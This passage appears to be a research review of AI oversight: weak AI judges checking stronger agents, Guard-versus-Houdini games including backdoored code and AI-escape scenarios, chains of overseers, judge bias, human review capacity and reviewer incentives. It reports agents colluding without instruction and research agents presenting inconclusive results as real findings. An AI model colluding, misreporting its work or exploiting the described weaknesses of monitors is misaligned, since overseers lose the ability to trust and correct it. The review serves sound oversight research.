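Agents can coordinate without being told to. Gradient Institute reports that in 2026, agents that AI companies were training and testing found one another and began working together, although each was meant to work alone. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which trading algorithms learned by trial and error and colluded. Neither finding shows whether mixing models makes collusion less likely.

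Testing this would require separating collusion from shared habits. The traders in Ross and colleagues' simulation all sold at the same time because they had read the same comments, without any agreement between them. An observer who saw only their trades might suspect collusion. Changing what some of the agents read might have stopped them, but banning communication between them would not have.

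## How well can a weaker AI evaluator find faults in a stronger agent's work?

The earlier example of agents monitoring their peers assumed that detection falls along an Elo curve as the capability gap widens. Detection may fall more slowly, because checking work can take much less skill than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 are right. Similarly, a weak model can run a stronger agent's program on test data and see whether it crashes.

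This advantage disappears when checking means redoing the work. If the data-cleaning agent merged two suppliers into one, the evaluator has to work out for itself whether they are the same company. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing in the text points to what is missing. The evaluator is also more likely to make a mistake on a longer report. If it judges each claim correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it judges all 20 claims in a report correctly only 36% of the time.

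Early experiments were encouraging. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained large models on the answers of smaller ones and found that the large models could become more accurate than their supervisors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The large models improved from 75.1% to 82.5%, while their supervisors scored 79.2%. But the supervisors had been trained on the tasks and were more accurate than the large models at the start, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems about supervising an agent that is better at the task. The gains were largest where supervisor and student made different mistakes, so the students were probably learning new things as well as making better use of what they knew.

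In 2024, Khan et al. and Kenton et al. tested weaker models as judges of debates between stronger ones and found that interacting with a stronger agent can make a judge more accurate. Later work compared many more judges and treated debate as one of several forms of oversight.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between two AI models. The Houdini, usually the more capable model, tries to do something that the Guard tries to prevent or detect. Up to 14 models played each game in both roles, and each model received separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini for each game. The paper compares these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

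They model the rating in a game, $E$, as a function of the general rating, $g$:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play properly, so small improvements don't help. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points to its rating in the game. Above $g_2$, more general ability doesn't raise the rating, as in noughts and crosses between perfect players. Engels and colleagues tested this pattern on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the strategy.

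The slope determines how much a gap in general ability affects the Guard's chance of winning. Suppose Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, and both roles have the same slope. With a slope of 1, a Guard that is 400 points behind in general ability wins 9% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the gap in the game is 200 points and the Guard wins 24% of the time. With a slope of 1.5, it wins 3% of the time.

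### Chains of overseers

A large gap can also be split into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, if the oversight succeeds, becomes the trusted overseer of the next. More links make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If both slopes are 1, the total gap is 400 points, and a Guard has an advantage of $a$ points over a Houdini of the same general ability, a chain of $n$ equal steps succeeds with probability

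$$P = \left(1 + 10^{(400/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 16.8% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

In this example, splitting the gap into steps hurts when the game is even and helps only modestly when the game favours the Guard. The Guard's advantage matters far more than the number of steps.

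Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of four games and calculated how often the best chain would succeed at a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | The Guard's task | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after three rounds of argument | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy among the players | Rises faster than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
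| Backdoor Code | Recognise that a program contains a hidden malicious function | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing. Encouragingly, better debaters weren't harder to judge. Both sides have a debater, so extra skill in arguing for the false answer is countered by extra skill on the other side. Better judges did better on three of the four sets of questions.

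Houdinis, the AIs trying to escape, also gained little from general ability in Wargames. The best chain's success rate there must therefore be low (9.4%) mostly because the first monitor rarely stops even a weak AI.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to alter a program so that it passed its usual tests but gave a wrong output on one chosen input. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The Guard's win rate therefore fell as the capability gap widened, but its detection rate for working backdoors didn't. The scoring also didn't penalize false alarms, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose.

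The 10.0% projection for this game may be too pessimistic. It extends the Houdinis' steep line without a plateau, but that line rises because a larger share of backdoors work, and this share can't exceed 100%. After that, the line would keep rising only if stronger models wrote subtler backdoors.

All four projections are extrapolations, because the models tested had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points rather than 400. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although Engels and colleagues note that errors in linked steps could build up or cancel out. They told models to act as adversaries instead of training them to, and they never ran a chain of steps. The next step in a chain also requires the losing model to be trustworthy, and a Guard's win does not make it so.

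### Work the evaluator could not have done itself

A more direct test is whether judges do worse on questions they can't answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, using answers from three smaller models. They measured judging by F1, which combines the share of correct answers a judge accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.75 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.74 on the rest. The other ten judges had gaps of 32 to 56 points.

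Much of this gap comes from how the score works. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, whether or not it knows the answer. If 80% of the answers to easy questions are correct, its F1 is 92. If only 15% of the answers to hard questions are correct, its F1 is 40, although its ability to tell right from wrong hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues found that every judge leaned towards accepting answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that Llama 3.1 405B accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. After adjusting for whether the agent's answer was correct, the researchers found only a weak correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and judging the agent's answer well. The judges were mostly stronger than the agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a weak evaluator judges a strong agent.

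Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared judging answers with repairing them. They took answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant faults in them, such as swapped names, reversed conditions or omissions. For example, removing the condition from a database command that should delete inactive accounts makes it delete every account. A small model then tried to repair each answer, once with feedback about the fault and once without.

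Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of these repairs in which only the version made with feedback had fixed the fault. It chose the fixed version in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the fault unaided, and in 72.2% where it could do so only with feedback. Its error rate was more than twice as high on faults it couldn't repair alone. This may simply be because some faults are hard for any model to notice. The judge still usually recognised a repair it had failed to make unaided, which supports the idea that checking is easier than doing.

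A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the fixed version in 80.9% of cases when the small model had written both repairs, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had written them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the capability gap, because the faults that Gemini 3 Flash failed to fix without feedback were probably harder, but the drop could still mean that more capable agents are harder to judge. On complaints from real conversations, the same judge was right in only 34 to 54% of cases. Those figures are less reliable, because the automatic labels for which answer had solved the problem agreed poorly with a human check (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted faults).

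### Faults in research agents' work

Research agents search for sources, use tools over many steps and write long reports, so a fault can occur long before the final text. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted one fault at a known place in an agent's work. Two human annotators checked that the altered version contained the fault and the original did not. Fourteen judges then scored the two versions separately, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows how often six of the judges succeeded, as a percentage.

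| Judge | Reasoning (140 cases) | Tool use (132 cases) | Final report (200 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 43.2 | 32.5 |

No judge exceeded 55% in any column. General capability did not predict performance well. GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5.4 on reasoning and beat it on reports, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did best on reasoning.

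Results also depended on the type of fault. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of 11 faults in the structure of tool use, but on only 20 of 54 in groundedness (whether the agent's steps rest on evidence). Checking individual steps or passages worked better than scoring the whole work at once, especially for structural faults that span several stages.

The judges scored each version but weren't asked whether it contained a fault, so these percentages aren't detection rates. A judge that gave both versions the same score was counted as failing. Some low results, such as Qwen3-32B's failure on every reasoning case, may therefore reflect coarse scoring. But a filter that used such scores to reject bad work would still let the same faults through.

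Training a model to judge may help more than choosing a larger one. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, note that small models trained this way often outperform larger general-purpose ones. They also ask whether such judges remain reliable when newer models produce the answers, which matters if operators upgrade their agents more often than their evaluators.

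### What the evaluator can see

Any evaluator that sees only the answer will miss some faults. In one case from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), someone asked an agent what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the agent replied that its sources didn't give a figure. The reply looked careful, but one of the sources gave a price range. A judge missed the error all three times when it saw only the answer, and caught it when it saw the sources.

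Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each assessed 1,100 claims with and without the source document. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5 and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5 and 79.5% with it. Having the document raised scores by about 20 points, while scores differed by about 2 points between judges.

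In a separate test on answers written from retrieved passages, the most capable judge had an F1 of 0.217 without the passages, while a mid-tier judge had 0.336 with them, so greater capability didn't make up for the missing text.

In another of the experiments, a judge without the original article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences in news summaries, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. The judge was much better at telling wrong sentences from correct ones when it had the article, but the detection rate alone would have hidden this because it fell slightly.

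Extra reference material doesn't always help a judge. When the judge received a correct, human-written summary as well as the article, its false alarm rate rose from 31% to 70%, probably because it treated sentences missing from that summary as errors. For questions with only one right answer, however, adding that answer improved balanced accuracy by about 5 points. One judge kept 98% of its full-source detection rate when it saw only the source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

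An evaluator that can't see enough of the task can make an agent's work worse if the agent acts on its comments. In one experiment, models revised their answers after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them feedback raised the share from 84% to 87%.

These results have limits. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and say that most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. Three judges cover a narrow range of capability. The source also helped little with some material, raising balanced accuracy on long-document summaries only from 68.9% to 70.0%. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges missed many of the faults even though the record of the agent's work included its reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' replies.

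When evaluators use tools, their access to information can depend partly on their capability. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that assess whatever context they receive from evaluators that carry out explicit checks. An evaluator that can search may find a missing document itself, if it realises it needs the document and has permission to read it.

### Judges that resemble the agent

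An evaluator that shares the agent's misconceptions will accept its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same errors, which is a problem for a single evaluator as well as for a panel.

Goel and colleagues measured the overlap with a score that corrects for chance. In its simplest form, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

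where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version also counts whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. They tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was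 more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. The cause may be shared ignorance more than preference, because a judge that grades from its own knowledge has no reason to reject a mistake it would have made itself. The study is correlational, so it can't separate the two explanations.

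Excluding the agent's own model from judging isn't enough to keep the judge from sharing the agent's mistakes. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and confirmed Kim and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one could therefore narrow the capability gap but make the judge's mistakes more like the agent's.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

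Evaluators can correct for an unreliable judge by having people label a small sample of the work, measuring the judge's average error on that sample, and subtracting it from the average of the judge's verdicts on a larger set. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

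The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. With unlimited verdicts, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to a fraction

$$1 - \rho^2$$

of what it would be without the judge. Suppose an agent answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge's errors are independent of the agent's. A judge with 80% accuracy reduces 1,000 human labels to about 830, and one with 90% accuracy reduces them to about 610. A judge with 98% accuracy, far better than the agent, reduces them to about 190.

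Shared errors make this worse. If the judge and the agent were both 90% accurate and always wrong on the same questions, the judge would approve every answer and save no labels. If their errors never coincided, the number of labels needed would fall from 1,000 to about 560, close to the theoretical limit.

A judge that agrees with people at a high rate can still rank a better agent below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and gets the other 16 wrong. Agent A answers the same 84 correctly and 4 more, and agent B answers the same 84 and 8 more. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 96 because it shares 12 of the judge's mistakes, while B scores 92 because it shares only 8. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal happens on such questions whenever every agent knows everything the judge knows and more.

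In the experiments, savings rarely exceeded half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit matters most for the strongest agents, because there may be no better model to judge them.

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so accepting a small bias is one way around it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to estimate a plausible range for the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, then keeps the final estimate consistent with that range. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and treating the judge's confident and uncertain verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels.

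Correcting a judge for a known preference can also make it less accurate. Judges often favour long answers, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) reports a set of summaries on which human scores also rose with length (correlation 0.79). Removing the effect of length there made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The correction helped on another set, where human ratings didn't favour the judge's preferred style. It's impossible to tell which case applies from the judge's scores alone, so someone still needs to compare them with a trusted standard.

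## How well can people oversee agents that are more capable than they are?

AI judges are usually checked against human verdicts, but human reviewers have limits too. They may be unable to tell good work from bad, lack the time to look at it all, or have too little reason to look closely. These limits need different remedies, because more time doesn't help a reviewer who can't follow the work, and training doesn't help one who is paid the same without reading it.

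Only the reviewer's inability to judge an agent's work comes directly from the capability gap between them. The volume of work to review grows because agents are fast and easy to copy. Reviewers also have less reason to check the work as agents become more reliable, even if the reviewer is still the better expert.

### Judging the work

Many controlled studies of people checking AI output involve tools that make one prediction at a time. The technology in studies from 2024 and earlier is outdated, but their findings show how reviewers go wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises several. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people who rely too heavily on an automated aid make errors of omission, such as missing a problem it didn't flag, and of commission, such as following bad advice. Bernstein and colleagues (2023) found that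 wrong AI output can mislead radiologists who would otherwise have been right. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of AI assistance varied widely between radiologists, and that some performed worse with it.

People can also give an AI too little weight. Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his collaborators studied hundreds of professional radiologists, some of whom had access to an AI tool that on its own outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists. According to *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the Wharton business school's summary of a discussion with Moehring, radiologists did about as well with the tool as without it. They trusted their own judgement too much and overlooked that they and the AI were often using the same information. When a radiologist and an AI use the same information, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems,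 as it is with a panel of similar models.

A recent test shows that specialists can still recognise poor work by very capable agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each paper. They completed all the engineering without human help. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, with confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5.

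The agents ruled out ideas using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented inconclusive results as real findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of these problems during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

This is a narrow counter-example to the claim that people can no longer judge what frontier agents produce. The agents were good engineers but poor researchers, and the verdicts depended on research skill, where the reviewers were still ahead. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, which few evaluators have done, and Kirgis and colleagues say that such grading takes days. The test can't show how often reviewers would reject a good paper, because neither agent produced one. The reviewers also knew that agents had written the papers, and someone who rejected all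 AI-written work on principle would have reached the same two verdicts.

Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. NeurIPS ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees assessed the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

An expert can also miss a fault because the result looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology lab that tests agents on routine tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within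 the test's tolerance. The team discovered the shortcut only by checking the agent's steps.

People who know the subject can check some of an agent's work quickly. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lab's lead researcher plots the positions of two legs and looks for opposite movements. Without repeating the analysis, he can see whether the results still resemble a walking fly. But the plot can look normal even if every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from 0 and one that counts from 1.

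Agents can also influence reviewers by explaining their work. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's account of its reasoning can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and that even a coherent explanation may not improve the review. But a persuasive agent isn't always harder to oversee. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If the agent's explanations raise these figures to 95% and 60%, the reviewer catches 40% of the errors instead of 70%. If the explanations instead raise acceptance of correct outputs to 98% and leave acceptance of wrong ones at 30%, the review improves.

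Evidence that AI can change people's opinions doesn't show that it can persuade evaluators to accept bad work. To test that, researchers would need to give reviewers both good work and work with known faults, and compare how often they accept each with and without the agent's explanations. Reviewers can avoid the agent's influence by running its code or reading the sources it cites before they read what it wrote about them.

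### Keeping up with the volume

Reading everything an agent does can take far longer than checking its answer. In an example from Passi and Singh, researchers asked a system of five agents which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Someone with a list of birthplaces and a map could probably check the answer sooner, but wouldn't learn how the agents had reached it.

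*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by the end of the study period it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

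The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The average load per reviewer roughly doubled, and the company moved much of the work to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
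| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The counts changed more than these percentages because the total number of pull requests tripled. If all the figures share a baseline, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many as before without comment.

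He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings offer limited reassurance, because someone has to notice an error before undoing it, and people had reviewed a smaller share of the changes. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and that the company didn't assign AI use at random.

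None of this required the AI to be better at programming than its reviewers. A capability gap could add to reviewers' workload if more advanced work takes longer to check. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. But the number of review rounds was the same, so the delay may have come from time spent waiting in queues rather than harder reviews.

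Public code shows a similar pattern, with more variation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports on open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and this rate hardly changed over the period. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a small number of prolific people. Among contributors that the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate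 fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already lower than that of other contributors before the researchers could detect any AI-written code, so AI can't explain the whole difference between the groups.

### Giving people a reason to look

A reviewer with enough skill and time may still find that checking an AI's work isn't worth the effort. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human–AI contracting paradox, in which a firm has to pay people more to check carefully as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general model that includes this result as a special case.

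In this model, the AI's output is wrong with probability $p$. A reviewer chooses an effort level $e$, which has a personal cost of $c(e)$, and corrects a wrong output with probability $q(e)$. The employer can't see the effort, only whether the final output is correct, which happens with probability

$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e)).$$

Suppose the employer pays $R$ for each correct output. A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay only in cases where the AI was wrong. A reviewer who doesn't mind risk therefore stops adding effort when

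$$R\,p\,q'(e) = c'(e),$$

where $q'(e)$ and $c'(e)$ are the gain in detection and the cost from slightly more effort. If $p$ falls to a tenth of its value, $R$ has to rise tenfold to keep effort the same.

Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$ under any linear rule of this kind. They also prove that pay grows without limit under any rule based only on accuracy, but the minimum they establish for these more general rules grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, this minimum is proportional to $\log(1/p)$, so it doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

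A simpler scheme pays a bonus for each error caught. Suppose a check costs the reviewer $5 of effort and always finds an error if there is one. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the bonus has to be at least $50 to cover the reviewer's effort, because only one check in ten earns it. If 1% are wrong, it has to be at least $500. Planting known errors in another 5% of outputs raises the share with errors from 1% to 6% and lowers the minimum bonus to about $83.

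This scheme is only an illustration, and its cost differs from that of the accuracy-based one. A $500 bonus on 1% of outputs averages $5 per output. Paying $500 for every correct output costs much more, because the reviewer also receives it whenever the AI was right anyway. The table shows the smallest payment that makes checking worthwhile under each rule.

| What the employer pays for | Payment if 10% are wrong | Payment if 1% are wrong | Average pay per output |
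|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct output | $50 | $500 | $50 or $500 |
| Each error caught | $50 | $500 | $5 |
| Each error caught, with 5% planted | $33 | $83 | $5 |
| Each planted error caught, with 5% planted | $100 | $100 | $5 |

Paying for caught errors is cheaper on average, but someone has to confirm every error a reviewer reports. Reviewers' income is also unpredictable. With an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs has a 37% chance of finding no errors and earning nothing. Planting errors in the outputs makes the bonuses smaller and more regular.

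The last row follows Yin and colleagues' proposed method, in which the employer pays reviewers bonuses only for finding planted errors. The payment doesn't depend on how reliable the AI is, and the employer already knows the right answers. The errors can be deliberate changes to the AI's output or real mistakes that people corrected in the past. In tests, the method reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. Those tests assumed a formula for how reviewers respond to pay, so they don't show how real reviewers would behave.

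Planted errors have to look like the agent's real errors, or reviewers can learn to look only for the planted ones. Making them realistic is harder when the agent is more capable than the employer, because the employer can only plant errors it understands. Planted errors are therefore a better test of whether reviewers are paying attention than of whether they can judge the agent's work. A reviewer who catches every swapped name might still miss a subtle flaw in the agent's reasoning.

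Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says firms may also rationally delay using advanced AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged. The silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied don't clearly support the theory, because reviewers whose workload had doubled could have approved more code without comment whatever their incentives.

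Even a well-motivated reviewer can check an AI's work too little if they overrate the AI. In Qi and Wang's model, workers with limited capacity decide how much effort to put into each project. If they judge the AI accurately, their total results improve as the AI gets better. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes their total results worse. If they underrate it, their total results still improve as the AI gets better, but more slowly.

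Suppose a reviewer checks every output of an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and catches 80% of its errors. About 2% of the outputs are still wrong after the review. The operator then upgrades to an agent that is wrong 4% of the time, but the reviewer thinks it hardly ever fails and checks only a third of its work. Now 2.9% of the outputs are wrong after the review, although the agent is better. (The reviewer has also saved time, which Qi and Wang's model would count as a benefit if it led to more finished projects.)

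People can misjudge an AI tool even after using it. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers believed AI had saved them time, although they had worked 19% more slowly with it. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal showed little sign of noticing which model had represented them.

### Deciding which agents to check

When a reviewer can't check everything, the spread of capability across agents matters as well as the gap between the agents and the reviewer. Suppose one agent produces 50 outputs with a 1% error rate and another produces 50 with a 15% error rate. On average, the 100 outputs contain 8 errors. The reviewer has time to check 20 outputs and finds any error in those 20.

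Spread evenly, the checks find an average of

$$10 \times 0.01 + 10 \times 0.15 = 1.6$$

errors. If the reviewer knows which agent is weaker and checks only that one, the average is

$$20 \times 0.15 = 3.0.$$

If both agents had an error rate of 8%, the reviewer would find an average of 1.6 errors however the checks were divided. Visible dispersion therefore nearly doubles the number of errors the reviewer finds. When dispersion is hidden, half of the checks go to an agent that is almost always right, but the result is no worse than with two equal agents. False labels are worse, because a reviewer who mistook the stronger agent for the weaker one and checked only its work would find an average of 0.2 errors.

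A reviewer who can tell the two agents' outputs apart, but doesn't know which agent is weaker, can learn a little about that from the first checks. If the reviewer checks five outputs from each agent, then uses the other ten checks on the agent with more errors, or splits them evenly after a tie, the reviewer finds about 2.0 errors on average. The improvement is small because the first ten checks end in a tie 44% of the time.

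The same reasoning applies across a single agent's tasks. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything, because people then know where to look for errors. A payment scheme can also take advantage of differences in reliability. If each check costs $5, a $50 bonus for each error caught is enough to get the weaker agent's work checked, but not the stronger agent's.

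Reviewers should check the weaker agent unless one of the stronger agent's errors does more than 15 times as much damage as one of the weaker agent's. That could easily happen if the operator gives the stronger agent the most important jobs. Checking the stronger agent is also less useful if the reviewer can't recognise many of its errors, since a check that finds only a third of them is worth only a third as much.

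A reviewer who never checks the stronger agent also won't notice if it gets worse. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026) in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. Reserving 2 of the 20 checks for the stronger agent would lower the average number of errors found from 3.0 to 2.7. Over ten batches, those checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error if the agent's operator had secretly switched to a model with a 15% error rate, and an 18% chance if the agent hadn't changed.

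## What experiment would show that wider dispersion causes adverse selection?

No market experiment described so far let buyers choose which agent to hire, let agents leave, and varied the spread of capability while holding its average fixed. An experiment with all three features could test this hypothesis:

*With mean capability fixed, wider dispersion lowers the quality that buyers receive when capability is hidden, and lowers it less or not at all when capability is disclosed.*

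The hypothesis fails if quality doesn't fall in the hidden markets, or if it falls just as far in the disclosed ones. A drop that occurs only in the hidden markets is due to adverse selection only if the strong sellers are the ones leaving.

### The market

Suppose each market has 40 sellers and 50 buyers, all AI agents. The sellers do short, separate tasks with answers that researchers can check. Their success rates are spread evenly from 60 to 80% in some markets (narrow) and from 40 to 100% in others (wide), so the mean is 70% in both. In half of each kind of market, buyers see every seller's success rate. In the other half, buyers know only the range, and sellers get new names each round so that no seller can build a reputation.

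A correct result is worth 120 points to a buyer. In each round, buyers make offers, and each seller either accepts one or receives a payment from the researchers of one point for every percentage point of its success rate. This payment stands in for the other customers a good agent might have, and it gives the strongest sellers the most reason to leave. Buyers make the offers so that sellers can't use a high price to signal quality.

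The model with evenly spread quality makes these predictions:

| Market | Price in points | Sellers that trade | Success rate of work sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, hidden | 84 | 100% | 70% |
| Wide, hidden | 60 | 33% | 50% |
| Narrow, disclosed | 72 to 96 | 100% | 70% |
| Wide, disclosed | 48 to 120 | 100% | 70% |

One of the two spreads has to be below the model's threshold, which is 14 points either side of the mean here, and the other has to be above it. If both were below it, the model would predict no difference, so finding none would be uninformative.

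The experiment needs several rounds because buyers have to learn what they are getting. After each round, they see the average success rate of the work sold. If they base their next offers on that average, the price in the wide hidden markets falls from 84 to 74, 69 and 65, and comes within a point of 60 after seven drops. Twenty rounds would be more than enough for it to settle.

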